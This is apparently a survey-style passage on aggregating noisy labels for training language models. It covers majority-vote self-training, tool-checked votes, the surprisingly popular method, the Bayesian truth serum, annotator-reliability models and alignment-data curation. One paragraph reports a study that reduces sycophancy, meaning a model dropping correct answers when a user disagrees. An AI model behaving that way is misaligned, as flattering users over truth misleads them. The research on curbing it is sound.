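He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that this kind of training converges on the model's initial majority answer, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. A complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by

e^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous state. If each round doubles the odds, a majority answer that starts at 60% reaches 75% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after five. The rival answer falls from 40% to 2%. Actual updates cover only part of this distance, but in the same direction.

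In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded the model's confidence instead of agreement between its answers, because their theory treats the two as similar signals. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

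Training on a wrong answer to one problem can still help a model solve another. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model was trained separately on six problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two problems outside the training data. Mathematics problems share methods, so a model can practise useful steps even when its final answer is wrong. Training on a wrong answer about an isolated fact, such as a birthday, offers no comparable benefit.

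On larger data sets, training by majority vote at first matched training on true answers, but accuracy later fell while agreement among the model's answers kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, though this did not happen on small data sets.

Lin and colleagues found that, on the MATH-500 problems Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training but almost never by the last third. They call the early period, when a correct answer can still win the vote, the correct-answer extinction window. It ended sooner on harder tests.

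Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose problems that had turned out badly. Degraded problems rarely recovered, though, which is more informative. The share of sampled answers that were correct fell from 41.1% while the majority answer was still changing often to 3.3% once it had settled. At that rate, a sample of 64 contains about two correct answers. They cannot win the majority vote, so they get a reward of 0 and become rarer.

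This shows that the model stops giving the answer, but it may still encode it. None of these studies looked for the lost answers in the model's internal activity.

### Wrong majorities that more samples can't fix

Wang and colleagues divide the errors of a majority vote into two kinds. Population-majority bias occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong, so the vote would be wrong even with unlimited samples. Finite-rollout variation occurs when a limited sample happens to produce a different winner than unlimited samples would.

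For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the sample has a different winner. The probability of a wrong label is then

(1 − B) · V + B · (1 − V)

If the model is right with probability ρ and gives m answers, V is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Drawing more samples reduces V, which helps when the model's most probable answer is right. But when that answer is wrong, V is the probability of getting the correct label by chance, so drawing more samples makes a correct label less likely.

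Suppose the model is right 40% of the time. With 64 samples, V is at most exp(−1.28), or 0.28, so the label has at least a 72% chance of being wrong. The true chance is higher. The table also shows the exact probability when a coin toss breaks ties.

| Answers sampled | Minimum probability of a wrong label | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 27% | 79% |
| 64 | 72% | 95% |
| 256 | 99% | 99.9% |

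A single random answer would be a better label than the voted answer. If the model were right 60% of the time, the vote would pick the right label with the same probabilities, and more samples would help. The correct answer can also win the vote when the model is right 40% of the time, if the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, as in the earlier example with eight different errors.

A true claim held only by a minority is less likely to survive this training. If a model has learned to give the false answer A 90% of the time and the true answer B 10% of the time, B has almost no chance of winning a majority vote among 64 sampled answers. The first round of training therefore rewards A, and later rounds push the probability of B towards zero.

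Majority voting is unreliable for rare facts when the model has no clear favourite among the possible answers. Suppose a model has narrowed a birthday down to 19 equally likely dates. One date will win the vote by chance, with about a 5% probability of being right. Because few answers match that date, training strongly reinforces each one that does. A model that was uncertain can therefore become confident in a false date.

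Wang and colleagues conclude that developers generally can't identify population-majority bias without outside supervision, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025, agreement among its answers approached 100% even though almost all the labels were wrong, and its accuracy eventually fell to zero.

The paper's method therefore deals only with sampling variation. It makes more cautious updates on questions where the vote is weak. It also stores answers on which all samples agreed, whether or not they are correct, and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, training on ordinary majority votes lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the cautious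 method raised it to 45.3%.

### Small rewards for frequent minority answers

A vote reduces 64 answers to one label and ignores how the other answers were distributed. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this loss of information formally. Lin and colleagues' minority-preserving sampling uses some of the lost information by giving a small reward to any losing answer that appears at least eight times in 32 samples, but only while the majority answer keeps changing.

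This alone raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on four mathematics tests from 24.1% with ordinary voting to 27.6%. The gain was about two percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues then combined it with two other measures, which shrink the rewards on unstable questions and skip many updates on contested questions once the vote has settled. The combination cut the share of degraded problems for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 from 53.8% to 24.0%, while the share of learned problems rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

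When the vote between answers is close, the rule delays the point at which one answer dominates, which gives the correct answer more time to become the majority. The rule doesn't favour correct answers over wrong ones, and Lin and colleagues found that larger rewards for minority answers made results worse because they supported wrong answers too.

The rule also does little against a clear wrong majority. With the settings used, it takes effect only if the majority answer has changed in at least two of the last five steps. When a model is right 40% of the time on a two-answer question, the majority among 64 sampled answers changes only about once in ten steps, so the rule would rarely take effect. An answer with a 10% share would also usually fall short of the required eight appearances.

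Developers can also use the model's confidence, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measures from the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step of an answer. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this method scored slightly higher than their combination on Llama-3.2-3B but lower on the two Qwen models. Confidence can separate careful reasoning from lucky guesses, but a model can also be confident in a false belief.

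### Abstaining when the vote is weak

Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, no answer counts as correct. Their method also penalizes answers with less than 12.5% of the votes, but only if the model was at least as uncertain as average while producing them.

With 32 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary voting. With 64 samples the advantage was smaller (22.8% versus 19.0%), probably because a larger sample makes the vote more reliable.

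Abstention can lower accuracy when correct answers are scattered. On Minerva, a set of science problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with abstention and 31.6% with ordinary voting. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to the small model's limited knowledge of physics and to correct answers written in different forms, which split the vote. The strict thresholds then left the model with too few rewarded answers to learn from.

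The penalty for rare answers is a more direct risk to unusual correct ones. Nearly all the answers it penalized on AMC were wrong, but that is weak reassurance, because most rare answers are wrong anyway and the concern here is the few that are correct. The uncertainty condition seems to protect some of these, since removing it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 3.6%.

Abstention works well for the birthday with 19 possible dates because no date is likely to reach 37.5% of the votes, so the model doesn't become confident in an arbitrary one. The training could still penalize the right date along with the others. Abstention offers no protection for a disputed claim, because a wrong answer with 60% or 90% of the votes passes both thresholds, and a correct answer with 10% is in the range where the penalty can apply.

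### Checking the answers with tools

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add evidence that doesn't come from the vote. A second language model translates each answer's reasoning into a short computer program, runs it and compares the result with the answer. Answers that pass the check get extra votes:

weight = ω if the answer passes, and 1 if it does not

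The label is the answer with the largest total weight. In the main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ω was 5.

The method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and mathematics test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with the method and 15.8% with ordinary voting. With 16 samples per question, the method reached 20.0% and used less than half the computation of ordinary voting with 64 samples. When the model checked its own answers with the tool, its accuracy was 16.7%, so most of its gain depended on a separate verifier. Two other models kept nearly all of their gain when they checked their own answers.

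A more reliable check improved accuracy on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. The verifier turned each puzzle into logical constraints and passed them to a solver. Ordinary voting lowered the model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the solver's help raised it to 78.5%.

Tool checks can overturn a confident wrong majority, but the weight given to verified answers limits how small the correct minority can be. Suppose that every correct answer passes the check and counts as five votes, while every wrong answer fails and counts as one. Suppose also that the wrong answers all agree. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, they win by 200 votes to 60. If only ten are correct, they lose by 50 to 90. At this weight, the correct answer needs more than a sixth of the original votes to win.

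A developer could count only the answers that a verifier accepts, but verifiers make mistakes. The one that Liao and colleagues used with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B classified only 73.2% of answers correctly. Discarding the answers it rejected worked less well than keeping them and giving the accepted answers more weight.

The table applies each rule to the three cases above, assuming a perfect tool check.

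| Rule | Wrong answer 60%, right answer 40% | Wrong answer 90%, right answer 10% | 19 equally likely dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | Usually rewards the wrong answer | Rewards the wrong answer | Rewards an arbitrary date |
| Minority rewards | Rarely take effect | Rarely take effect | Rarely take effect |
| Abstention | Usually rewards the wrong answer | Rewards the wrong answer and may penalize the right one | Rewards no date |
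| Tool check, weight 5 | Rewards the right answer | Rewards the wrong answer | Usually rewards the right date |
| Tool check, verified answers only | Rewards the right answer | Rewards the right answer | Usually rewards the right date |

Only the tool checks can reliably help when the model is confident in a wrong majority answer, because the other rules use only the model's own outputs. Adding more models to the vote has a similar weakness if the models share the same error, as with committees of reward models.

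The last column also assumes an automatic way to check answers, which most factual questions lack. A program can recompute a sum or solve a logic puzzle, but it can't work out a person's birthday or the cause of stomach ulcers. Checking those answers would require a birth record or the results of a clinical trial.

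## What lets a pipeline tell dissent from error

A rule that uses only the number of documents giving each answer can't reliably tell correct dissent from error. If 90 documents give answer A to a question and ten give answer B, the counts are the same whichever answer is true. A rule that always picks the same answer from the same counts will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the rule picks B with probability q, it is right with probability q when B is true and 1 − q when A is true, so it can't be right more than half the time in both cases.

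Majority voting can still be the best rule on average. If the more common answer is true for 95 of every 100 questions with this split, a pipeline that always follows it makes only five mistakes, but each one discards a true claim held by the minority. To keep any of those claims, the pipeline needs information that would differ depending on whether the majority or the minority is right.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this limit for language models used as judges. Suppose several models label each claim in a data set as true or false, and a developer wants to know θ, the share of claims that really are true. The frequency of any voting pattern u is

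p(u) = θ · q₁(u) + (1 − θ) · q₀(u)

where q₁ and q₀ are the pattern's frequencies among true and false claims. The developer sees only p. If the votes had nothing to do with the truth, q₁ and q₀ would both equal p, and the equation would hold for every θ from 0 to 1. More votes can't rule this out. Nor can the assumption that true claims get at least as many "true" votes as false ones, because "at least" allows the two to be equal.

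### Asking people what others will answer

Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg often also know that most people get this wrong, while those who say Philadelphia expect others to agree. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this difference in what they call the surprisingly popular method:

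1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person to predict what share of the others will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer whose actual share exceeds its average predicted share.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital. 65% say "yes", but on average they predict that 83% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, compared with a predicted 17%. It wins because it is more popular than people predicted, even though most people voted "yes".

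Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to tell dissent from error. Prelec and colleagues show this with idealized versions of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The respondents share the same background knowledge and reason perfectly from it. They know how the votes would split if each answer were correct, but not which answer is correct.

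| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before anyone's private evidence | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if "yes" is true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is true | 67% | 17% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |

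The two questions have identical votes and confidences but different correct answers, so no rule based only on votes and confidences can get both right. The forecasts, however, differ. People who are unsure which case they are in predict a vote split between the two possible ones. The true answer always gets more votes in the actual case than in the alternative, so its actual share is higher than the forecast.

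Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions for dermatologists to diagnose, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so gave the method little information.

The artworks show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and allowed for this when judging an unfamiliar piece, so the vote counted the same background knowledge once per person. An average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about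 25%.

### Mixed results outside general knowledge

Later tests on future events found smaller benefits or none. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018) reported that the method outperformed every alternative in one season of American football. In *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi traced part of this result to a coding error. The method had picked 170 of 256 winners, not 174, which they describe as slightly worse than the majority of the same participants.

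*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three tests with analysis plans registered in advance. Among all participants in the football test, the method was right 51.4% of the time and the majority vote 53.9%. Among those who scored in the top fifth of a football quiz, the method was slightly ahead, at 60.2% to 59.0%. It also had small leads among people who did well on a quiz before the 2018 US elections (82.7% to 79.6%) and among basketball fans (67.3% to 65.9%). Among people who only rated themselves as experts on politics, however, the method did worse than the majority vote.

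Sports results are a hard test because nobody knows them in advance, so there may be no group like the people who know about Harrisburg. The method can then select a mistaken minority's answer. In the football data, 22% of participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, while participants predicted on average that 20% would give that answer. The method therefore selected the Browns, who lost. It could also select a hoax that has more followers than people suppose.

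Recent evidence is more favourable for questions with known answers. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. In most of the response formats, participants also predicted other people's rankings. When they ranked four items and predicted the most common ranking, using the predictions raised the correlation with the true order from 0.13 to 0.54 under one voting rule and from 0.40 to 0.62 under another. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using such data to train reward models, but they tested only rankings.

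### Paying for honest forecasts

A participant who wants "no" to win can predict that almost everyone will say "yes", which makes every "no" vote look more surprising. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, discourages this by scoring the forecast as well as the answer:

score = ln(x̄ₐ / ȳₐ) + Σₖ x̄ₖ · ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

Here a is the participant's answer, x̄ₖ is the actual share of participants who gave answer k, yₖ is the participant's forecast of that share, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

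If everyone forecasts 83% "yes" and the actual share is 65%, the first term is 0.72 for "no" voters and −0.24 for "yes" voters. The forecast lowers each participant's score by 0.09. Someone who instead predicts 99% "yes" to help "no" win loses 0.97. The penalty discourages this if participants care about the score, but a company that wants its product to win may gladly accept it.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the score to train a language model without labels, so that it would stop abandoning correct answers when a user disagreed. The model answered each question many times, and each time it also predicted how its other answers would split. When a user disagreed with it on true/false questions, the share of answers it changed fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

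This training brings out what the model already believes. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their theory concerns the model's own belief, which need not be correct. If a model has learned a false claim from most of its sources, it will give the user that false claim when it reports honestly.

### Why a version for language models did worse than a vote

Several language models can also act as a crowd. They don't need to make forecasts, because a developer can estimate from their past answers how often one model agrees with another. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Majority Voting* (not the study of confidence rewards, which has the same main title). They simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 79.9%.

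In a small example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess. On one question, the accurate models answer "yes" and the guessers both answer "no". Because the accurate models have always agreed in the past, the method predicts about 2.33 "yes" votes and 1.67 "no" votes. Each answer gets two votes, which makes "no" surprisingly popular, so the method wrongly chooses it.

Ai and colleagues attribute the result to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the method less to correct. The simulation also made the models' errors independent, so they shared no misconception. In addition, an average rate of agreement contains no information about the particular question, unlike the forecast of a person who knows that others confuse Philadelphia with Harrisburg.

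The researchers therefore reversed the correction, using the forecasts the models would have implied if they had given other answers. This raised accuracy in the simulation to 90.5%. They also used patterns of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and weight its votes. On exam questions where at least two of four real models had chosen the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time and the weighted vote 24.8%. The right answer could at best tie on these questions, so the weights helped mainly by breaking ties.

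### Estimating how reliable each source is

If some sources are known to be more accurate than others, a minority can win a vote. Suppose one source is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the accurate source says B and the other two say A, the odds in favour of B are 19 to 2.25, a probability of 89%. Eight of the weaker sources would have to agree on A to outweigh the better one.

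Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates such accuracies without knowing any correct answers. Each annotator has a confusion matrix C, whose entries give the probability that the annotator chooses one label when another is correct. If πₖ is the overall frequency of label k, the probability that k is correct for an item is

P(k) ∝ πₖ · C¹(k, label 1) · C²(k, label 2) · …

with one factor for each annotator. The procedure starts from a guess, such as the majority label, and alternates between two steps. It uses the current matrices to estimate the correct labels, then uses those labels to re-estimate the matrices, until the numbers stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when language models agree little with each other, or when one of them may have a bias of its own.

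Multiplying the factors is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose two annotators always make the same mistakes and are right 70% of the time, while a third is right 90% of the time. Because the first two always agree, the model fits the data best by treating both as perfect. The third agrees with them only 66% of the time, so the model estimates the third annotator's accuracy at 66%. It therefore ranks the best annotator last, and more data increases the statistical confidence in that ranking.

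Knowing each annotator's true accuracy isn't always enough to tell dissent from error. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which share training data and make the same mistakes. A method that uses the correct accuracies but assumes the judges are independent still picks the wrong label, because it counts one piece of evidence twice. Copied web pages cause the same double counting.

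*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and do so more when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Adding better judges may therefore add less independent evidence than it seems to. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models worked well for choosing among 12 candidate answers, but that shared errors limited how well it could work.

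Some pipelines score each model by how often it matches the majority label. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) does this with eleven models. The majority labels came close to human labels on standard tasks such as sorting encyclopedia entries by type. But on a disputed claim, a model that was the only one to be right would lose points for it. The protocol also flags items for possible human review when the models disagree, which is a safer use of the same votes.

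Questions with known answers give a better measure of reliability. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events such as political decisions. He set the models' weights using 160 questions with known outcomes, then tested the weights on 94 later ones. The weighted forecasts were more accurate than a simple average and than any single model. Such weights help with a disputed claim only if sources that were right about settled questions are also more likely to be right about this one. This isn't always so, since the physicians who blamed stress for ulcers were right about most other diseases.

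### Short lists and a few verified examples

When most of the data may be wrong, an algorithm can sometimes narrow the possibilities to a short list that a few checks can then settle. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies data in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and the rest can be anything, including deliberate lies. If α is one half or less, the false points can imitate the genuine ones, so no algorithm can be sure which group is which.

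List-decodable learning returns a list of at most m candidates instead of a single answer, and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. This is possible because false data either resembles the genuine data too closely to change the result much, or differs enough to form a separate group, whose answer the algorithm can list as another candidate. If 10% of the data is genuine, there can be at most ten separate groups of that size.

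Choosing from a list of m candidates takes about log m verified examples. If each check rules out half of the candidates, four checks are enough for ten. Conversely, if k verified examples are enough to learn the answer, an algorithm can build a list by drawing many sets of k points from the untrusted data and learning a candidate from each. At least one set should contain only genuine points.

The approach is most useful when one answer resolves a disagreement across many documents. Suppose 90% of the worked solutions in a mathematics corpus expand a(b + c) to ab + c, and 10% correctly expand it to ab + ac. A majority filter would keep the false rule. A list would contain both rules, and a single calculation would then identify the correct solutions throughout the corpus. The value of 2(3 + 4) is 14, but the false rule gives 10.

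Rare facts don't benefit in this way, because verifying one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. A fact that appears in one of 10,000 documents could also require a list of 10,000 candidates. List-decodable learning suits minorities whose documents agree with each other, but it doesn't justify discarding isolated claims. The proofs cover problems such as estimating averages and separating clusters, where the loss is bowl-shaped, so their guarantees don't extend to large neural networks.

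Verified examples can also show how far to trust a set of votes. Chen and colleagues derive limits on the share of true claims, θ, when a judge accepts at least a fraction a of the true claims and rejects at least a fraction b of the false ones:

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

Here w is the share of all claims that the judge accepts. If a checked sample shows that a is at least 0.9 and b at least 0.8, and the judge accepts 70% of a data set, then between 62.5% and 77.8% of the claims are true. These limits hold even if the judges share errors, but they don't identify which claims are true. They also hold only if the checked sample represents the rest of the data. A sample of settled questions would overstate how well the judge handles disputed ones.

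The verified examples need a better basis than expert consensus. If a developer in 1980 had asked leading physicians to prepare a trusted set on stomach ulcers, the set would have repeated the majority's mistake.

### Evidence from outside the data

A proof, a measurement or a birth record can settle a question regardless of how many people believe each answer. The physicians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and later trials showed that ulcers usually did not return after antibiotics killed the bacteria. These findings did not depend on how many textbooks blamed stress. Tool-checked votes bring similar evidence into training when a program can test the answer.

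The surprisingly popular method can't replace such evidence. It can find an answer that a few people in the crowd already know, but Prelec and colleagues note that if participants' information is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. A trial can produce information that nobody had before.

When checking an answer directly is impractical, the reasons given for it can show which checks are worth making. A reviewer can compare "The bacterium was present in these patients, and the ulcers healed after antibiotics" with medical records, but has nothing to follow up in "I have always heard that it's stress." Reasons also help separate errors from legitimate disagreement. But language models can easily produce convincing reasons for false claims, so a reason deserves weight mainly when it leads to something a reviewer can verify.

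| Extra information | Cost | How someone could game it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of others' answers | One more question for each annotator and item | False forecasts, or more supporters than people expect | Good on some general knowledge, mixed on future events |
| Source reliability | Keeping a record of who gave each label | Being accurate on easy items and lying on important ones, or using several accounts | Good when errors are independent or outcomes are known |
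| Small trusted set | Careful checking of tens or hundreds of items | Learning which items are in the set and being honest only on those | Proofs for simple problems, and some use in labelling |
| Outside evidence | From a fraction of a second for a program to years for a trial | Forged records or invented reasons | Good in mathematics and logic, but hard to automate elsewhere |

### What to keep, set aside and check in alignment data

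Most of these methods need to know who gave each label, so developers have fewer methods to choose from when they publish only an average or a majority. Chen and colleagues point out that two votes from reliable models and two from unreliable ones give the same count but different evidence. When they estimated how much text in a data set was toxic, recording which of three models cast each vote roughly halved the range of possible answers.

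Xu and colleagues favour publishing individual labels and cite an update of HelpSteer2 that added each annotator's scores to the original averages. They also report that after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether five matching labels came from people who judged independently or from people who followed the same misleading instruction.

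Forecasts and written reasons take annotators' time, so a developer could request them only for factual items whose labels differ. If 39% of pairs are disputed, as in MultiPref, this would save about three fifths of the extra work. The developer would then miss errors that all the annotators share, which is a reason to include some undisputed items too. Web pages rarely include forecasts, although a writer who begins by saying that most textbooks are wrong comes close to making one.

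Setting suspect items aside instead of deleting them lets a developer measure what a filter removes. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 labels, and reviewers carefully check a random 100 of the flagged labels and find that 30 are correct. The filter has then flagged about 600 correct labels, with a margin of roughly 180 either way.

A random sample can still miss the rarest cases. If 1% of the flagged items are true claims held by a minority, a sample of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding such claims by separately sampling items on which several dissenters give the same answer. Second-split forgetting could help sort the remaining items, since it tends to identify isolated errors that similar examples contradict.

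The items that pass the filter also need checks, because a filter that flags only disagreement misses mistakes that the models and annotators share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which two strong models disagreed with the human labels in a data set of arguments about the minimum wage. Many of the labels were wrong, and in a few cases the models were wrong too. The study warns that nobody checked the cases where the models and annotators agreed, so it can't give the models' true accuracy.

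Relabelling requires stronger evidence than setting an item aside, because a wrong correction adds a new error. Suppose an annotator and four judges are each right 80% of the time, and all four judges reject the annotator's label. If the judges' errors are independent, the probability that the label is correct is 1.5%. If there is a 10% chance that the judges share a bias that makes their four verdicts equivalent to one, the probability that the label is correct rises to 16%.

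When judges agree, *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and models, estimates both the probability that the current label is right and the probability that the judges share a bias. It updates both estimates as new judgments arrive. More judges of the same kind would do little to distinguish these two explanations for the agreement, but one check against a reliable record could be enough.

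Some claims still cannot be checked when training begins. For these, a developer can keep both competing answers, with their sources and reasons, and train the model to describe the disagreement. If a trial or a newly found record later settles the question, the correct answer will still be in the data.
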